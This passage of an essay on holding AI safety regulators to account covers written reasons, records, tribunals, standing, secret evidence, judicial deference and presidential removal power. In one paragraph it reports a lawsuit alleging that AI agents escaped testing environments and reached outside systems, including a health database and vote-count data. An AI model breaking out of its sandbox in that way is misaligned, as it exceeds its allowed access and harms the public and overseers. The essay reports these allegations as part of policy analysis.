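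A forum also has to find the right person to question, which is difficult when many people contribute to a decision. Lutnick signed the June order, Kessler's bureau runs export controls, and Kessler pointed to another office when asked who had done the analysis. Blaming everyone would be unfair to a junior analyst who only ran a test, and blaming only the top official might let a careless adviser escape. A statute can at least require one senior official to sign each order and answer for it, while the record shows what everyone else contributed.

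### One order from its reasons to the annual report

Suppose an AI safety office orders a developer to hold back a model for 90 days. The office's published standard allows a delay if a model breaks into a copy of a hospital's network in at least half of its attempts, and the office says this model succeeded in 60%.

The order should come with written reasons that state the standard and the result and explain why a shorter delay would not work. Without them, the developer can't tell whether to repair the model, dispute the test or wait. Officials could also come up with a better reason after somebody sued. American courts try to prevent this by judging an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, a rule that dates from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943).

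The office also has to keep the evidence behind its reasons, including the logs of each attempt, the version of the model it tested, rivals' results on the same test, and its messages to ministers. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights, but the record showed that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request. If his staff had used disappearing messages, the judges would have had little evidence besides his word.

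Notice gives the people affected a chance to correct mistakes. When the developer reads the order, it realises that the office tested an early version of the model, without the filter that customers will use. Without notice, the office would have kept relying on the wrong result, much as the Pentagon relied on a memo that misdescribed Anthropic's control over its models. The hospitals waiting for the model also need notice, because they must find another way to check their networks for three months.

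The developer then asks a tribunal to order a new test. With the filter, the model succeeds in only 35% of its attempts. If the developer could appeal only to the office, the head of the office would have to admit her own mistake, and she might prefer to fault the filter. The members of a tribunal have less reason to fault it if she cannot dismiss them. They also have to rule quickly, because a ruling on day 100 would come after the order had expired.

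The tribunal cancels the order, and the developer releases the model. If the tribunal could only declare the order mistaken, the developer would win its case but still be unable to sell the model. The tribunal should also be able to protect the public. If the new test had shown that customers could switch off the filter, the tribunal could have kept the delay in place while the office decided again.

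The office reports to the legislature once a year. Suppose it issued twelve orders that year, the tribunal cancelled five, and four of those concerned the same developer. A tribunal that hears one case at a time might never notice the pattern, but legislators who read the report can see it and question the head of the office, rewrite the standard or cut the office's budget.

Bovens warns that a government can have too many accountability forums as well as too few. An office that had to write separate accounts of one order for a court, two committees, an auditor and an ombudsman would have less time to test models. It could save much of that effort by giving all of them the same record.

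### Elections and challenges

Elections are a poor way to challenge a 90-day delay to a model. Voters judge a government's whole record at once, and few would change sides because a hospital had to wait for the model. Pettit therefore wants citizens to be able to challenge particular decisions as well as vote. In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), he argues that elections help to stop governments from ignoring shared concerns, because parties compete to find popular causes. Elections are worse at stopping policies that serve only some people, since a majority may like those policies. He compares voters to authors and challengers to editors, who can reject a text but do not write it.

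Legal challenges are expensive, and a developer can afford many more of them than its users can. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why organisations that often go to court tend to do better than people who go once. The organisations know the procedures, and they can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those that may set a useful precedent.

This imbalance could distort policy even if every judge were fair. Suppose a safety office makes two mistakes, delaying a safe model and clearing a dangerous one. The developer of the safe model sues and wins, but nobody sues over the dangerous model, because its developer is pleased and the public does not know about it. After a few years of such cases, officials learn that only delays get them into trouble.

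The remedy is to help other people bring challenges. Abolishing challenges would make the imbalance worse, because developers would then take their complaints to the White House in private, where money and connections count for at least as much. Many US states already pay an advocate to represent households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices, and an AI statute could create a similar office for users and bystanders. The Equal Access to Justice Act lets individuals and small organisations recover legal costs if they defeat the federal government and its position was not substantially justified.

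### Who can challenge a refusal to act

Developers sometimes have good reasons not to sue, as Anthropic had in June. Customers who lose access to a model should then be able to sue, and so should researchers whom officials leave off a list of approved users. Competitors understand the technology well enough to spot a mistake, but they gain whenever a rival's model stays offline, so it would be safer to let them submit evidence than to let them demand a delay.

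People endangered by a model's release usually want to challenge officials' failure to act, which American law makes difficult. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution challenged the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose it had never approved. The Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review such refusals, because an agency with limited staff has to choose its cases.

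That argument is reasonable, but it also protects an office that overlooks a dangerous model because the developer is a friend of the president. The developer is unlikely to complain. Under *Chaney*, Congress can let courts review such refusals by setting guidelines for when an agency must act. A statute could let anyone submit evidence that a model meets the published standard of danger, and require the office to reply with reasons within 30 days. A court would check whether the office had considered the evidence, without deciding whether the model was dangerous. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) when it rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars.

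### The suit to freeze frontier development

No federal agency has a comparable duty to answer petitions about frontier models, and some campaigners have asked a court to restrain the companies directly. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen, a consumer group, brought the case with the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Nagle reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring each company from building or deploying any system more capable than its most advanced current model. They also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

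The suit makes a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms the health, comfort or property of a whole community. They cite AI agents that allegedly escaped testing environments and reached outside systems, including a government health database and state vote-count data. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they also cite a California law that bars developers from using an AI's autonomy in causing the harm as a defense.

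The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue, which under this law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting resources to deal with a practice that threatens its mission. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports that the plaintiffs say they have had to respond to nearly daily crises linked to AI. Federal courts have become stricter about this kind of argument, which may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court.

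Nuisance law gives the nonprofits a plausible case. A judge does not need a new statute to stop a factory from poisoning a river, and California courts have applied nuisance law to companies that promoted lead paint. But the lead was already in people's homes, while the worst harms in this complaint have not happened. The nonprofits try to make up for this by citing the companies' own warnings, including statements by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. These warnings are relevant evidence, but if courts relied on them heavily, developers would have a reason to say less about their models' dangers.

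A judge who granted the injunction would intervene in frontier AI more drastically than any US official has so far. She would have to give public reasons, and the companies could appeal. But the Unfair Competition Law is so general that developers could not have learned from it how capable their next models could legally be. She would also have to decide how to compare two models' capabilities, how to check what five companies do in private, and when to end the freeze. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, himself says that a pause requires government inspections and the authority to halt prohibited work, according to UA.News. A court could appoint a monitor, but a legislature is much better able to create and fund an inspectorate.

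News reports from November mention no ruling in the case. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes a similar request that was also pending, in which Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. Attorneys general have a better claim than nonprofits to speak for the public because most are elected, although this also gives them a reason to seek headlines.

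### Secret evidence

Some secrecy is necessary when officials review AI models. If a safety office published the method a model used to break into a hospital's network, attackers could copy it. The office also has to protect intelligence sources and developers' trade secrets. But it can publish the standard it applies, how many reviews it has done, how long they took and what it decided. Even technical details may need only temporary protection, since a flaw is much less useful to attackers once hospitals have fixed it.

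De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades the US government has published export control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. By contrast, De Mooy writes, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June to stop publishing its model assessments. An ethics watchdog has since sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Even if the watchdog wins, it could receive heavily redacted pages, because public records law exempts properly classified documents.

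A judge can hear secret evidence in private. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does this when the government wants to monitor suspected foreign agents, usually with only the government's lawyers present. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. That count understates the court's scrutiny, since its presiding judge reported in 2013 that its questions had led to substantive changes in about a quarter of applications over three months.

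But judges can question only what officials show them. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. The inspector general then examined 25 other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one.

Britain tries to solve this problem with special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person it concerns. After seeing it, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person, who may be the only one able to explain an innocent phone call. In 2011 most of Britain's special advocates told the government that these closed procedures were inherently unfair. Special advocates can still help, though. In 2009, after special advocates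 had tested the secret evidence, a Canadian judge rejected the government's case that Hassan Almrei, a Syrian refugee, was a security threat. The judge also found that officials had not been candid with the court.

Cleared advocates might be more effective in disputes about AI, because a large developer may employ engineers who have security clearances. An office could show these engineers its test results without telling them which foreign army wanted the model. A small company or a group of patients would have no such engineers and rely entirely on the advocate.

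Courts can also make officials disclose unclassified evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled two years later that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. Without this right, a simple mistake can last for years. Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, learned in 2005 that she was on the no-fly list, and the government fought to keep its reasons secret. At her trial in 2013, an FBI agent admitted that he had filled in a form wrong. Her lawyers later claimed more than $3 million in fees.

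Inspectors general can read classified files without a lawsuit, so they are well suited to checking secret reviews. But they can only recommend changes. The defense secretary, whose department includes the NSA, can also halt an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, as long as Congress receives an explanation. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs, as about 17 did in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

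### How far judges should defer

A judge who sees all the evidence may still understand it less well than officials do, so some deference makes sense. Too much deference lets officials conceal ordinary failures. After a US bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. A victim's daughter obtained the report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the equipment.

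The Court was more careful in January 2025, when it ruled on TikTok's challenge to a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. The justices deferred to the government's predictions about how China might use Americans' data, but they decided the case on the public record, without relying on the secret evidence the government had filed.

How much a judge should defer depends on what she has to decide. A dispute over a delayed model might raise five issues.

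| Issue | Deference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute allow this order? | None | Interpreting statutes is a judge's job, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) |
| Did officials give notice and reasons? | None | She can read the documents herself |
| Did they treat a rival's model the same way? | Little | Comparing two files takes some technical help but no military judgment |
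| Does the model have the dangerous ability? | Some | Officials ran the test, but another expert can repeat it |
| How likely is an attack if the developer releases it? | Considerable | The answer depends on intelligence and on guesses about foreign governments |

How far judges defer to officials should also depend on whether the officials used the expertise they claim to have. A judge has good reason to trust engineers who ran a published test many times, and much less reason to trust a minister who never consulted them. She can check whether the minister did so if the office has kept a proper record.

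### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Engineers and inspectors are useful to a judge only if they can safely report an unwelcome result. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent.

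Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on accountability, writing that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him so that voters know whom to blame and whom to fire. The argument has some force, because a voter angry about the Fable 5 order could punish a president for it but could not vote against an AI commissioner with a seven-year term.

However, the president is a good forum only if he wants officials to follow the law. If he has a grudge against a developer, he can dismiss an official who refuses to act on it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a related objection in her dissent, writing that the majority had turned a duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026).

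After this ruling, Congress probably cannot protect the head of a federal regulator from dismissal if that regulator has the power to delay models. It is less clear whether Congress can still protect ordinary staff, including engineers who test models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a scholar who found it notable that the majority mentioned no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them.

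The ruling leaves several ways to keep some decisions out of the president's control:

- Federal judges have life tenure under the Constitution, so Congress can require officials to get a judge's approval before they delay a model.
- The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. A tribunal for AI disputes might qualify.
- The majority noted that a body that only investigates and informs may be assisting Congress rather than exercising executive power. An inspectorate that tested models for Congress but could not give orders might fit this description.
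- The decision concerns the federal president, so a state could still give its own AI regulator a fixed term if the state's constitution allows it.

On the same day, the Court ruled on Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Fed's special history may justify job protection for its governors. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the administration had not allowed Cook to argue her case. The justices voted five to four to leave her in office while the lawsuit continued. Roberts warned that a ruling for the government would have turned her protection into "little more than at-will employment" (Ballotpedia). If the president can remove an official only for a good reason, the official therefore needs a chance to dispute that reason, just as a developer does.

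### Five questions about the federal framework

De Mooy accepts that a government may reasonably review powerful models before release. Her proposed test for the secret American framework is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it.

| Question | De Mooy's minimum answer |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Officials publish the categories of dangerous ability, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director decides, so that a developer can predict the result before training ends |
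| How long can a review last? | The framework sets a maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Officials publish the criteria. In August about 100 organisations had access under criteria that nobody outside could read |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | It gets a written explanation and a way to end the restriction, and it can appeal to another government authority |
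| What will the public learn, and when? | Officials publish yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, report to Congress, and announce any restriction promptly |

The default to release is the most demanding of these answers. It would stop officials from extending a review by doing nothing, but a developer could use up the review period by handing over files slowly. That period should therefore start only when the office has what it needs for its tests.

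De Mooy's appeal process is too narrow because only developers can use it. A researcher whom officials wrongly left off the access list could read the criteria and still have nobody to complain to. After *Slaughter*, the head of another federal agency probably answers to the same president, so that agency may also be a weak place to appeal, and a court would be better.

She also wants consequences for officials who fail to report, a requirement to notify an inspector general or Congress, and a framework that eventually lapses unless legislators renew it. These additions matter more than her closing claim that legitimate regulation depends on how transparently officials use their authority. Bovens would regard transparency as only a precondition for holding them to account.

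Two bills in Congress would answer some of the questions. De Mooy writes that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The bill sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, though she would rather use computing power as a first screen than as a definition of danger. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

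As De Mooy describes them, both bills mainly produce information about companies. A committee might learn that a model had broken into a bank, but not that officials had delayed a rival's model for two months without giving a reason. Legislators could require yearly figures on the reviews themselves, or ask for them without passing a law. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, have stressed the need to regulate AI. From January they will lead the committees that can summon officials to testify. The intelligence committees already hear classified evidence in private, so secrecy would be a poor reason for refusing to answer them.
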